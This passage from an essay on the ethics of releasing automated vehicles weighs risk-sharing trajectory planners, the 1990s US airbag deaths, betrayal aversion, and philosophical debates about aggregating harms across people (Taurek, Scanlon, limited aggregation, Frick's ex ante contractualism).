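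The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, made every group safer than the standard planner did, judging by the 100 highest risks for each group. The car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but pedestrians and cyclists faced much less. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as shifting risk to the car, and say that pedestrians and cyclists gain more than the car's occupants lose. Pedestrians and cyclists were still in the most danger because collisions hurt them more.

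The simulated crashes are weaker evidence. Geisslinger and colleagues think the crashes broadly confirm the risk estimates, but total harm to road users outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. They attribute such discrepancies partly to the small number of crashes. The benefit is therefore clearest in the ethical planner's own risk estimates, which it was built to minimise. The Technical University of Munich, where the team works, announced that it would test the software on the road with a research vehicle (TUM, 2023).

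### Later tests of the planner

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A driver with the automated car in a blind spot, for instance, may be much less able to predict the car's movements than the car is to predict the driver's. Tolksdorf and colleagues also cite Kirchmair and Paulo's criticism, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another.

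Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that can minimise the car's risk, other people's risk or the average of the two, and tested it in 683 simulated scenarios. Minimising the average instead of only the car's risk raised the car's risk by 7.5–8.7% and lowered the risk of each other road user by 8.4–22.3%. Minimising only other people's risk led to the highest combined risk, because it greatly endangered the car. The planner has no equality term, so other road users became safer just because it counted their risks.

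Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used Geisslinger's terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off person to train a planner by trial and error. They trained it on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo had recorded and tested it on 75 others. These are the average risks under the strictest limit on cost, with a standard planner for comparison:

| Planner | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
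|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

The ethical version was safer for everyone, including the car's own occupants, which is plausible because avoiding a near-collision protects both parties. But its risk to others varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.074 around an average of 0.071. Under the loosest limit, the selfish version was safer for the car. A simpler planner without memory of earlier moments put others at more risk after ethical training than after selfish training (0.213 against 0.158). Including fairness in the objective therefore does not guarantee that the planner learns to drive more fairly.

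### When equality costs lives

Risk equity as defined above does not increase expected deaths, because it only ranks options with equal expected deaths. But a planner with an equality term may choose a path with more total risk to make risks more equal. Suppose a car can take one of three paths past a cyclist, with these risks in millionths. The harm to the worst-off person is the same on each path.

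| Path | Risk to the car's occupant | Risk to the cyclist | Average | Difference | Cost at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 6.5 |

With equal weights for total risk and equality, the planner chooses path B, although B has a third more total risk than A. A fleet that repeatedly made such choices would cause more deaths. Someone might still defend B because it makes the cyclist safer. Path C is much harder to defend because it endangers the occupant more than A does and doesn't help the cyclist. The planner still ranks C above A because the risks are closer together, an example of what philosophers call levelling down.

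Giving equality a lower weight solves the problem with path C. If w_E is at most half of w_B, raising the safest person's risk never lowers the cost, however many road users there are. The planner would still choose B over A unless w_E were less than a quarter of w_B. Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights, which permit levelling down. They compared their planner only with planners that had no equality term, so their results cannot show how often levelling down happened.

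Another solution is to replace equality with priority for whoever faces the highest risk. This rule would still favour B over A, because the highest risk falls from 5 to 4, but it would give C no advantage. Geisslinger's term for the worst-off person differs because it depends on the severity of a crash and not on its probability. Used alone, it would favour a 1-in-100 chance of a moderate injury over a one-in-a-million chance of a severe one, which could greatly increase the total harm.

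Many people seem willing to accept some inequality in risk to protect more people. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 people in Germany to position an automated car between two other vehicles. The middle position gave both vehicles the same chance of a collision and made a collision least likely overall. Any collision would kill everyone involved. When the other cars carried one person each, participants chose almost exactly the middle. When one car carried more people, they generally moved away from it, which put the people in the emptier car at higher risk. They did so even when they imagined themselves inside the automated car and leaving the middle raised their own risk. The shifts were modest, and more than half of the original 4,104 respondents had failed a test of whether they understood the task.

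Sometimes authorities can protect the disadvantaged group without losing lives overall. In Goodall's case, suppose that making the automated cars drive more slowly on busy shopping streets would prevent the 100 extra pedestrian deaths. If this also reduced the number of occupants saved from 1,000 to 950, the restriction would save 50 more lives a year than an unrestricted release. But if the number of occupants saved fell to 700, it would save 200 fewer.

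## What makes a harm new, and whether newness matters

A car that kills 100 more pedestrians makes a familiar kind of death more common. The 50 deaths in the invented country are of a kind that human drivers hardly ever cause, and many people would object to them more strongly for that reason. Whether they would be right to do so depends partly on what is new about the deaths.

### Mechanisms, victims, culprits and protectors

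A harm can be new because of how it happens. If a faulty update makes thousands of cars brake at the same moment, people die in a way that no human driver could cause. A harm can also be new because of whom it affects, as when nearly all the danger falls on a group that used to be safe.

Sometimes the only new thing about a harm is who is responsible for it. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian on a crossing while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat, which the manufacturer has said is fine. Cars running red lights have long killed pedestrians, but here the police have to decide whether to arrest someone who wasn't driving.

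People seem to care a lot about who or what is driving. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, examines Liu and colleagues' survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Each person was asked about either human drivers or automated vehicles, so nobody was knowingly applying a double standard. Half of those asked about human drivers would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, while half of those asked about automated vehicles would accept only 0.028, a seventh as many. The survey's instructions gave crash and death rates about a quarter of the real American ones, which makes the two absolute figures less reliable than the gap between them.

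A device that people rely on for protection can cause the harm it is meant to prevent. The usual example is an airbag that kills someone in a crash they would otherwise have survived.

### How the categories change the count

Koopman and Widen's school-bus case shows how much depends on the way an analyst groups deaths. Suppose 1,000 people died each year before automated cars arrived, including 200 pedestrians, 50 children, and five children at school buses. Now 500 people die each year, all of them children at school buses.

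| Group | Deaths before | Deaths after | Additional deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| All road users | 1,000 | 500 | none |
| Pedestrians | 200 | 500 | 300 |
| Children | 50 | 500 | 450 |
| Children at school buses | 5 | 500 | 495 |

Total deaths fall by 500 however the analyst categorizes them, but the number of additional deaths ranges from none to 495. Splitting a category can raise that number but never lower it. If deaths fall by 30 in one half of a category and rise by 20 in the other, the whole category has 10 fewer deaths, but counting the halves separately gives 20 additional deaths.

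If categories are fine enough, every death is new, because no two happen at the same place and moment. An analyst could then count all 550 deaths in the invented country as new, against 1,000 prevented. If each new death counts three times, the net benefit is 1,000 − 3 × 550 = −650, whereas it would be 350 if only 50 of the deaths counted as new. Anyone who wants new harms to count for more therefore has to defend a particular set of categories as well as a weight.

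Dividing harms into narrow categories also produces apparent dangers by chance. Suppose an automated system halves the risk in each of 100 categories, from an average of ten deaths a year to five. In about seven of those categories, more people will die in the first year with the system than in the last year without it. An analyst who chose the categories after seeing the results could present any of the seven as a harm that automation had made worse.

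How deaths should be grouped depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for a fault should group them by cause, since one repair may prevent all of them, and someone worried about risk transfer should group them by victim. Neither purpose requires deciding whether a death is new. Little in the school-bus case is new, since human drivers also hit children at school buses. The case is disturbing because the victims are all children and die in the same way, which suggests that somebody could have prevented the deaths. Koopman and Widen add a second invented case, in which pedestrian deaths fall by 90% but all the remaining deaths are caused by automated cars rolling through stop signs, something human drivers also do.

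### Airbags in the United States

In the 1990s, American regulators had to deal with airbags that were saving many adults and killing some children. *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997), a rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that by 1 November 1997 airbags had saved about 2,620 people and killed 87, or about 30 saved for each person killed. Most of the deaths were in crashes below 15 miles an hour, and NHTSA believed that none of the 87 would have died if they had not been sitting in front of an airbag.

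Airbags killed 49 young children, 35 drivers and three adult passengers, according to an NHTSA brochure for car owners. Twelve of the children were babies in rear-facing seats. An airbag cushions a properly restrained person sitting ten inches from its cover because it has almost finished inflating when it reaches them, but it hits someone closer while it is still expanding. Short drivers tend to sit closer to the wheel, and ten of the 21 drivers whose deaths NHTSA knew about in March 1997 were no taller than five feet two inches.

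The overall ratio was 30 to 1, but it differed greatly between the two front seats. In figures that NHTSA published in January 1997, driver airbags had saved 1,500 people, and the agency knew of 19 crashes in which one had killed the driver, a ratio of about 79 to 1. Passenger airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, or about five people saved for each child killed. A later NHTSA evaluation found that first-generation airbags saved drivers and adult or teenage passengers but harmed people close to the airbag, especially infants and children. On the passenger side, the new harm was therefore also a transfer of risk from adults to children.

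In January 1997 NHTSA proposed letting any owner have an airbag permanently disconnected. In March it relaxed a crash test so that manufacturers could fit less forceful airbags, which they did in 1998 and 1999, partly by using less gas-producing propellant. The final rule in November was narrower than the January proposal. It let a dealer install a key-operated switch only if the owner certified that someone in a listed risk group used the car and NHTSA approved the request. The groups included young children, people with certain medical conditions and people who could not avoid sitting very close to the airbag. NHTSA judged that turning the airbag off would increase the danger for everyone else.

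In 2000 the agency went further and required advanced airbags, which inflate less forcefully or not at all depending on the severity of the crash or the occupant's size or position. By June 2012 the agency had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in vehicles of model year 2004 or later, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NHTSA Extending Air Bag Deactivation Rule* (2012).

NHTSA kept airbags in cars because they saved far more people than they killed, but it still treated the 87 deaths as a problem to solve. People disagreed about who was responsible. NHTSA stressed that the vast majority of victims could have avoided the danger by wearing seat belts, moving the front seat back or putting children in the rear. In *Statement on NHTSA's AirBag Rule*, Claybrook (1997), president of the consumer group Public Citizen, blamed manufacturers that had chosen designs with serious flaws.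 Both explanations can be right, and both imply that the deaths could have been prevented without giving up airbags.

A different fault appeared later in airbags made by Takata, which are in tens of millions of American vehicles. NHTSA warns that the defect may cause the airbags to explode. Airbags had already killed people by then, but not by exploding, so whether the Takata deaths count as new depends again on how the deaths are categorized.

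### Betrayal aversion

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff found in 2003 that many people would accept a higher overall risk of death to avoid a small chance of being killed by a safety device, which they called betrayal aversion. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes the main design. Participants chose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag's force would kill them in an accident they would otherwise have survived.

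Of 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, 200 would die in the first car and 101 in the second, yet more than two-thirds of participants chose the first. They had not misunderstood the arithmetic, because people who compared a 2% risk with a 1.01% risk, with no mention of a lethal airbag, preferred the lower one. Koehler and Gershoff found the same pattern with vaccines and smoke alarms.

Someone who prefers the first car must count the one death caused by the airbag as worse than 100 deaths from the crash, since 100 + 1 × 100 = 200. Few people would defend that weight if they saw it written down. People probably choose the first car because they want to eliminate a particular danger entirely, with little regard for how small it is.

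Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First*, ran five more studies and found several ways to weaken the effect. According to Time's *Why People Reject Things That Keep Them Safe*, each had between 120 and 246 participants. More people chose the safer car when the extra risk came from an airbag that failed to open than when it came from one that opened too hard, although the probability was the same. Graphs of the two risks also reduced the aversion but did not remove it. Participants were more likely to pick the safer car when choosing for someone else, which matters for release decisions because regulators choose for other people.

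Other experiments suggest that betrayal aversion is common but far from universal. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) found it in over a third of respondents in a preregistered survey of 888 Americans in March 2021, and it reduced acceptance of a vaccine by 8–26%. Aimone and colleagues studied betrayal by people instead of products. Fifty-six students could keep a safe sum or risk it for a larger one. They stated the odds of a fair return they would need to take the risk, first if another student decided the outcome and then if chance did. About 45% required better odds when a student decided than when chance did, while 32% did the opposite.

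The closest evidence on automated cars comes from *Death by automation* (Huang, van Cranenburgh and Chorus, 2020). The researchers asked 412 people in The Hague and Delft to choose between transport policies for 2045 that differed in travel time and in the number of deaths in conventional and automated vehicles. From these choices, they inferred how much weight people gave each kind of death. Half the participants first saw the current Dutch figures of 600 deaths a year from conventional vehicles and none from automated ones. This group gave a death from a technical failure in an automated vehicle 54% more weight than a death in conventional traffic, and a death from deliberate misuse, such as hacking, 122% more.

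The other participants first saw an expert's forecast in which technical failures of automated vehicles were already killing between 80 and 170 people a year. In this group the extra weight for technical failures fell to 12%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the extra weight for misuse fell to 71%. Much of the extra concern therefore seems to come from the starting figure of zero, and would shrink as automated vehicles became an ordinary cause of death. However, 41% of this group said they had ignored the forecast. The effect of the starting figure was not significant when Huang and colleagues modelled everyone's answers together, and became significant only after they left out the people who had ignored the forecast.

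The weights of 1.54 and 2.22 are also much smaller than the hundredfold weight implied by the airbag experiment. Even if each of the 550 deaths in the invented country counted as 1.54 ordinary deaths, the total would be 847, still fewer than 1,000.

*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) lists betrayal aversion among the biases against autonomous vehicles. Koehler and Gershoff are less sure that this aversion is a mistake. They point out that an airbag that kills a driver can also leave the victim's family and friends with a lasting distrust of carmakers and safety agencies, and a sense that the world is less orderly than they thought. Those harms are real, but they would justify choosing the first car only if they were as bad as 99 additional deaths.

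### Reasons for giving new harms extra weight

A new kind of death can be a warning of more to come. Suppose the engineers in the invented country expect one death of the new kind in 1,480 million miles but see one in the first 20 million. By the Bayesian formula for rare events, their forecast roughly doubles, from 50 deaths a year to 99. One more drunk-driving death would hardly change anyone's forecast. This reason does concern newness itself, since nobody can know a harm's rate accurately until it has a history, and it weakens as the record grows. But it justifies a higher estimate of deaths, and someone who has already raised that estimate should not also count each death as worse.

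New harms are often cheap to fix. Manufacturers have had a century to work on familiar crashes but only a few years on failures of automated driving, so more easy fixes remain for the newer failures. Koopman and Widen predict that people will react badly to a pattern of losses that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost, even if total harm has fallen. But the same complaint applies to old harms. Most people killed by airbags were unbelted or wrongly belted, and seat belts were also a cheap remedy for the familiar kinds of death.

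If a fault is cheap to fix, regulators have good reason to insist on the repair, but seldom to delay release. If engineers in the invented country need six months to correct the fault, waiting for them leads to 225 more deaths than releasing the cars at once and correcting the fault with an update. Delay makes more sense if the repair can't be applied to products already in use. NHTSA resorted to switches because millions of cars already had the older airbags.

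It also takes time for people to adapt to a new danger. Parents teach children to watch for drivers who are speeding or looking at a phone, but nobody knows yet what to teach them about a computer that misreads a road worker's signal. The parents who put babies in front of airbags had no reason to expect that a safety device would kill them, and NHTSA issued its brochure to help people learn faster. This lack of adaptation is part of what makes a harm new, and it makes the early death toll higher than the later one. A forecast should include the additional early deaths without giving them special weight.

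The related claim that victims have accepted the old dangers is much weaker. A pedestrian hit by a drunk driver never agreed to the risk, and neither did a child in the back seat. People have lived with human drivers for a long time, but most have had no practical way to avoid them.

Damage to trust can lead to more deaths if people go back to something more dangerous. In the invented country, each 1% of driving that returns to human drivers causes 4.5 more deaths a year. If the 50 new deaths frightened away 11% of users, their return to human driving would cause about 50 more deaths a year. Loss of trust has more to do with betrayal, or with who is responsible, than with newness. A company that hid an old fault for years could lose more trust than one that promptly reported a new one.

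Giving new harms extra weight because the public does is also somewhat circular. If the public's reaction rests on a misunderstanding, the authorities should try to correct the misunderstanding before they build the reaction into the rules. NHTSA did this in 1997 when it required vehicle owners requesting an airbag shutoff switch to certify that they had read about who was at risk.

### The reversal test

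In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. Someone who thinks increasing a quantity would make things worse should also consider whether reducing it would make things better. If they reject both changes, they should explain why the present level is best, and if they cannot, it is reasonable to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord's main example was human intelligence. Their double reversal test, which suits a release decision, covers cases where events have already moved the quantity and the question is whether to move it back.

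Suppose the invented country has had automated cars for thirty years. Each year 550 people die on the roads, 50 of them because of the peculiar fault. A minister proposes to ban the cars and have people drive again. This would prevent the 50 deaths but cause 500 others, raising the total by 450. Hardly anyone would vote for the ban. Drunk driving and drivers falling asleep would be the new dangers, and newspapers would ask why the government was introducing them. Someone who rejects the ban but would also have opposed the original release has to name a relevant difference between the two decisions.

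One difference is how well the figure of 50 is known. After thirty years it has been measured, whereas before release it is a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten. That is a good reason for caution about the estimate, but not for counting a new death as worse than an old one. An opponent who would refuse the release even if the 50 were certain needs a different argument.

Bostrom and Ord recognise that the harm caused by switching can justify keeping the current system, whether the switch is to automated cars or away from them. After thirty years of automated cars, many people would not know how to drive, and that alone would make a ban dangerous. Introducing automated cars also causes temporary harm while other road users learn to predict them. But if that learning period caused 900 additional deaths in total, saving 450 lives a year would make up for them in two years.

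A critic might instead say that causing 50 deaths is worse than failing to prevent 500. That position can be consistent, because it may count against both the release and the ban, but it depends on a moral distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them, which applies equally to old and new kinds of death.

The test's answer is less obvious if the victims differ. In the school-bus case, reversal means going back from 500 deaths, all of children, to 1,000 deaths among people of all ages. If each child loses 70 years of life and the average earlier victim lost 35, the total loss is 35,000 years in both situations. Some people would accept the additional deaths to spare the children, and would give the same answer whichever situation came first. They pass the test, so their objection to the automated cars is not status quo bias.

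Rejecting the ban also doesn't mean accepting the 50 deaths permanently, because the test compares only two options and there may be others. When airbags already in American cars were killing children, NHTSA left them in place but let only people at particular risk switch them off while manufacturers changed the design.

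## Whether gains to many people can offset harm to a few

In a 1985 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity* (2010), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi recalls asking his first-year law students whether the country should accept a gift from an evil deity. The gift could be anything that would make life more pleasant, as long as it saved no lives. In return, the deity would pick a thousand young people at random every year to die horribly. Almost all the students refused, and they were shocked that anyone could ask. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the car, which killed about 55,000 Americans a year.

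Human drivers in the invented country kill 1,000 people a year, the same number the deity would take. But the deity kills on purpose, while drivers try not to. Road traffic also includes ambulances and food deliveries as well as people on outings. And nobody had to accept all the deaths in one decision, because the number grew gradually as more people bought cars. This last difference doesn't apply to a release decision, since the authorities have a forecast of the deaths before they approve anything. In Calabresi's later version, the gift also saves lives, which makes the offer even more like a release decision. The deity might prevent 500 deaths a year and take 50 other lives.

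Whether the gains can offset the harm depends heavily on who those 50 people are. Suppose 49 million of the country's 50 million people travel by car, one million go everywhere on foot, and everyone now has the same yearly chance of dying on the road. In one version, everyone shares both the gain in safety and the risk of being among the 50 new deaths. In the other, which is a risk transfer, only car users become safer and only pedestrians are killed by the new fault.

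| Yearly deaths per million people | Without the system | Everyone shares the new deaths | Only pedestrians bear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car users (49 million) | 20 | 11 | 9.8 |
| Pedestrians (1 million) | 20 | 11 | 70 |
| Total deaths in the country | 1,000 | 550 | 550 |

### Adding up small benefits

The case for accepting some of the deity's offers starts from risks that people already take. Norcross (1998) relies on two principles. The first is that one person dying is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, which would kill five of them on average. The second is that five million people running that risk is better than each of them having a moderate headache for a day. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C), one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

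At that rate, the deity's thousand deaths would be worth accepting for a gift that spared each of 50 million people a hundred such headaches a year. Many people find this conclusion repellent, but both principles are hard to give up. The first is only a preference for fewer expected deaths. People act on the second when they drive to the shop for aspirin, and they don't think they have done anything wrong.

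### Taurek's coin and Scanlon's transmitter room

The most radical reply is that harms to different people can't be added together. Taurek (1977), in *Should the numbers count?*, pointed out that minor headaches in any number of people don't give anyone a migraine. C. S. Lewis had said much the same about two people with toothache, neither of whom feels twice the pain. Taurek applied this reasoning to deaths as well. He would toss a coin to decide between saving one stranger and saving a larger group, if he had no special reason to favour anyone. Sanders explains that the coin gives everyone the same 50% chance and so shows equal concern for each.

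One of Taurek's arguments, restated in Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), concerns a choice between saving one stranger's life and another's arm. The owner of the arm would be permitted to save it instead of the other person's life, and what a bystander ought to do must be the same as what the owner ought to do. So it can't be true that the bystander ought to save the life. Parfit asks whether some difference between the bystander and the owner could block this inference. An obvious difference is that the arm belongs to the owner. People may have some licence to favour themselves, but a road safety authority, like the bystander, would not be protecting itself.

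*Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) grants that one person's loss doesn't get bigger when others suffer the same loss, but asks why the others' losses should count for nothing. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that ignoring numbers leads to inconsistent choices. The inconsistency may arise because someone who follows Taurek will toss a coin between saving Ann and saving Bob, and also between saving Ann and saving both Bob and Carl, yet would surely rather save Bob and Carl than Bob alone.

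Taurek's reasoning doesn't rule out release when everyone shares the risk of the new deaths, because each person's own chance of survival improves and nobody has to add up gains and losses across people. But when only pedestrians bear that risk, it makes no difference on his view that 500 is more than 50. The authorities would apparently have to decide by tossing a coin, with 450 lives a year at stake, and few people would accept that.

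The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up harms across people in a less sweeping way. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) retells his case of Jones, a worker who has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to free him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for about fifteen minutes while millions of people are watching. Almost everyone thinks the broadcast should be interrupted, but if the viewers' annoyance added up, a large enough audience would justify leaving Jones there.

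Scanlon's theory, contractualism, explains this by comparing people one at a time. An action is right if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject, and individuals may reject a principle only on their own behalf, not on behalf of a total. No single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as Jones's. But Rüger (2018) notes in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that Scanlon lets numbers break ties when the strongest complaints on each side are equal. A pedestrian killed by the new fault and a car user who dies because the authorities held the system back both lose their lives. If the authorities consider only who dies, Scanlon's tie-breaker favors the 500.

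### Limited aggregation

Many philosophers want to stop the broadcast but still add up people's claims in harder cases. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. We ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death, but save one from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve explains both with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which *On Limited Aggregation* sets out. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more the person stands to gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. It is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker adds up the relevant claims on each side, weighted by strength, and ignores the others.

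There are several explanations of why weak claims don't count against much stronger ones. Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* describes Voorhoeve's 2014 explanation, which is that nobody could permissibly save their own finger rather than a stranger's life. Presumably somebody could permissibly save their own legs, so preventing paralysis can be weighed against preventing death, but preventing the loss of a finger can't.

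When only deaths are at stake, limited aggregation allows the deaths prevented to be netted against the deaths caused. All the claims are equally strong, so the authorities may release the system in both versions of the case. The result can be very different when the benefit is convenience. Suppose a faster setting for the cars saved each of the 50 million citizens one minute a day and caused 50 more deaths a year. The time saved would total about 35,000 years annually, while the victims would lose 2,000 years of life if each would otherwise have lived another 40. A full aggregationist, who adds up every benefit however small, might well accept the faster setting. A limited aggregationist would refuse it, even if the country had a billion inhabitants.

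This means that a category's weight in the net-benefit formula can't be a fixed number. A minute's delay counts when weighed against other delays, but not when weighed against a death. An authority can still weigh serious injuries against deaths, but it has to say how serious a harm must be to count against a death, and reasonable people will disagree about that threshold.

But ordinary driving also trades lives for convenience. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles that truly avoid aggregation work only for a few odd cases, and would rule out all action if applied to everyday conduct that carries some risk to others. Limited aggregationists usually want to allow driving to the shop, and the natural way to do so is to say that a tiny risk of death gives someone a much weaker claim than certain death does.

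### Horton's objection about combining choices

Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, attacks that move. Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, retells the argument with three cases, using "a zillion" for some enormous number:

- By snapping your fingers, you can cure one person's headache, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that somebody else dies. It seems fine to snap.
- By snapping your fingers, you can cure a zillion headaches, but one random person out of a zillion others will die. A limited aggregationist says that you must not.
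- You walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets, whose winner dies.

Pressing any single button has the same effect as the harmless-looking snap. Pressing all of them has the same effect as the forbidden snap, because every ticket then has a holder. So pressing all the buttons seems impermissible even though each press seems permissible.

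Wu replies that a series of permissible choices can be impermissible as a whole, even when no risk is involved. It is permissible to refuse to give up a zillionth of a dollar so that one stranger gains a dollar. But if you refuse a zillion times, you have kept one dollar and denied a dollar each to a zillion strangers, which seems plainly wrong. Anyone who accepts both judgements rejects the principle that Horton's argument depends on.

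This is a good defence of the person who drives out for aspirin, but a weaker one of a company that plans to deliver aspirin to millions of homes, because the company approves all the trips at once. A limited aggregationist who follows Wu may have to forbid the fleet while permitting people to make the same trips themselves, even though the number of deaths would be the same. *Limited Aggregation and Risk* (Lazar) and *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) both address how limited aggregation should handle small risks of death, but philosophers have not settled on an answer.

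An earlier objection of Horton's concerns merging groups of people. In Hart's version, a hospital can fund one of two wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has five people about to lose a limb. Hart stipulates that saving four limbs counts as much as saving one life, so the hospital should fund B. In a separate choice, Ward C has a hundred people facing paraplegia, and Ward D has a thousand about to lose a finger. Saving four fingers counts as much as preventing one case of paraplegia, so the hospital should fund D. If the administrators then merge A with C and B with D, the thousand fingers become irrelevant because they are now compared with a death, and the hospital should fund A and C, the wards it should have passed over when the choices were separate.

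Hart shows that every form of limited aggregation has this result, but does not think this is a fatal objection. Things often change in value when combined. A bookend is worth more with its pair, and a football team can beat opponents who are better in every position. Claims interact too, since a death on one side can stop a lost finger on the other from counting. That may answer the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves regulators with a practical problem, because two software updates could each pass on their own and fail as a single release. A developer might therefore get a different decision by changing how it packages them.

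### Risks that each person could accept

Contractualists have another way to permit ordinary risks. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges complaints ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. In the main example, which Rüger examines at length, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of these vaccines:

| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
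| Paralysing | Every child survives, but with one leg paralysed |
| Risky | Each child has a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| Selective | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 known children with a particular gene die |

Frick ranks the risky vaccine above the paralysing one and the paralysing one above the selective one, although the risky and selective vaccines both leave about 1,000 children dead. The ranking depends on what is best for each child considered separately. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The risky vaccine then has an expected value of 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 for her, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose it over a certain 8. The same is true for every other child, so the authorities can tell all of them, including those who die, that they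 did what was best for each. If the authorities chose the selective vaccine, they could not say that to the children with the gene.

If everyone shares the risk of the new deaths, releasing the automated system resembles the case of the risky vaccine. Everyone's overall risk falls, so nobody has a complaint. The commission behind German rule 9 gave much the same defence of general programming to reduce injuries.

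If only pedestrians bear the new deaths, each of them can complain of an extra risk of death of 50 in a million. If the authorities hold the system back, each car user can complain of missing a risk reduction of 10.2 in a million. The pedestrians' complaint is about five times as strong, and it doesn't matter that car users outnumber them 49 to 1. Frick's principle therefore rules out the release, even though it would save a net 450 lives a year.

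The release would become permissible if there were enough pedestrians. If the same 50 deaths were spread across ten million of them, each would face an extra risk of 5 in a million, while the 40 million car users would each gain 12.5 in a million. The break-even point is about 4.5 million pedestrians. Spreading a risk over more people makes it easier to justify to each of them, but it doesn't reduce the number of deaths.

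To justify the release to pedestrians, a company would have to consider their total risk as well as the new fault. If the system prevented 60 pedestrian deaths of the familiar kind and caused 50 of a new kind, pedestrians as a group would be safer, and someone with an average share of both risks would have no complaint under Frick's principle.

### The reply that someone will die

Ex post contractualists judge complaints by how people actually end up. If a million children take the risky vaccine, at least one will almost certainly die, and that child's complaint is about a death, not about a 0.1% risk. Ex post contractualists would therefore choose the paralysing vaccine over the other two.

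Rüger defends this approach with a case about 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of reinforced glass, leaving those 25 people alive but slightly disfigured. If Zeta is visibly in the weak box, contractualists will save Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. With a disfigured life worth 9.5 out of 10, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's principle then requires letting him kill the person in the weak box, but Rüger sees no reason why painting over the glass should change whether that person is saved.

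The objection has some force in the case of automated vehicles. Suppose a new fault stops the cars' cameras from recognising people on one model of mobility scooter. If the developer never tests for this, it can treat the deaths as a small risk to everyone. Testing would show that a few thousand people face nearly all the danger. Under an ex ante principle that relies on what the developer happens to know, the developer would benefit from not testing. Frick partly answers this by excusing ignorance only where finding out would cost more than people can reasonably expect, and a test on scooters would be cheap.

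Steuwer proposes a middle position, using cases from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. A government can contain a deadly pathogen in a way that costs Bob Johnson of Florida a leg, or in a way that kills one of 40 million Californians. In one version of the second option, the victim will be whichever Californian has a certain genetic predisposition. In another, a roulette wheel picks the victim at random. Otsuka would sacrifice the leg in both versions. Steuwer thinks the person with the predisposition faces certain death, and so can object even though nobody knows their name. With the wheel, nobody faces more than a 1-in-40-million chance of death, so the government may expose the Californians. On this view, the scooter riders have a strong complaint whether or not anyone has run the test, while victims of a truly random sensor error have only a weak one.

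Cases in which someone is certain to die are also less common than ex post arguments imply. In Otsuka's third case, a separate gun with a 1-in-40-million chance of firing points at each Californian, so the chance that anyone dies is only 63%. The 50 new deaths in the invented country may likewise be an average, produced by a 10% chance each year of one software fault that kills 500 people. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should discount the worst-off person's complaint by the chance that nobody suffers the harm, which is 90% in the software example.

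Contractualists who judge by outcomes (ex post) reject Norcross's second principle, because five million small risks will almost certainly kill someone, and a death is a much stronger complaint than a headache. Those who judge by prospects reject the first, because one person's certain death is a stronger complaint than anyone's one-in-a-million risk. For the invented country, the ex post approach is more permissive. Somebody dies whether or not the authorities release the system, so the complaints are equal, and the number of deaths breaks the tie in both versions. But the ex post approach would forbid the setting that saved everyone a minute a day, and perhaps much ordinary driving too.

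### Identified and statistical victims

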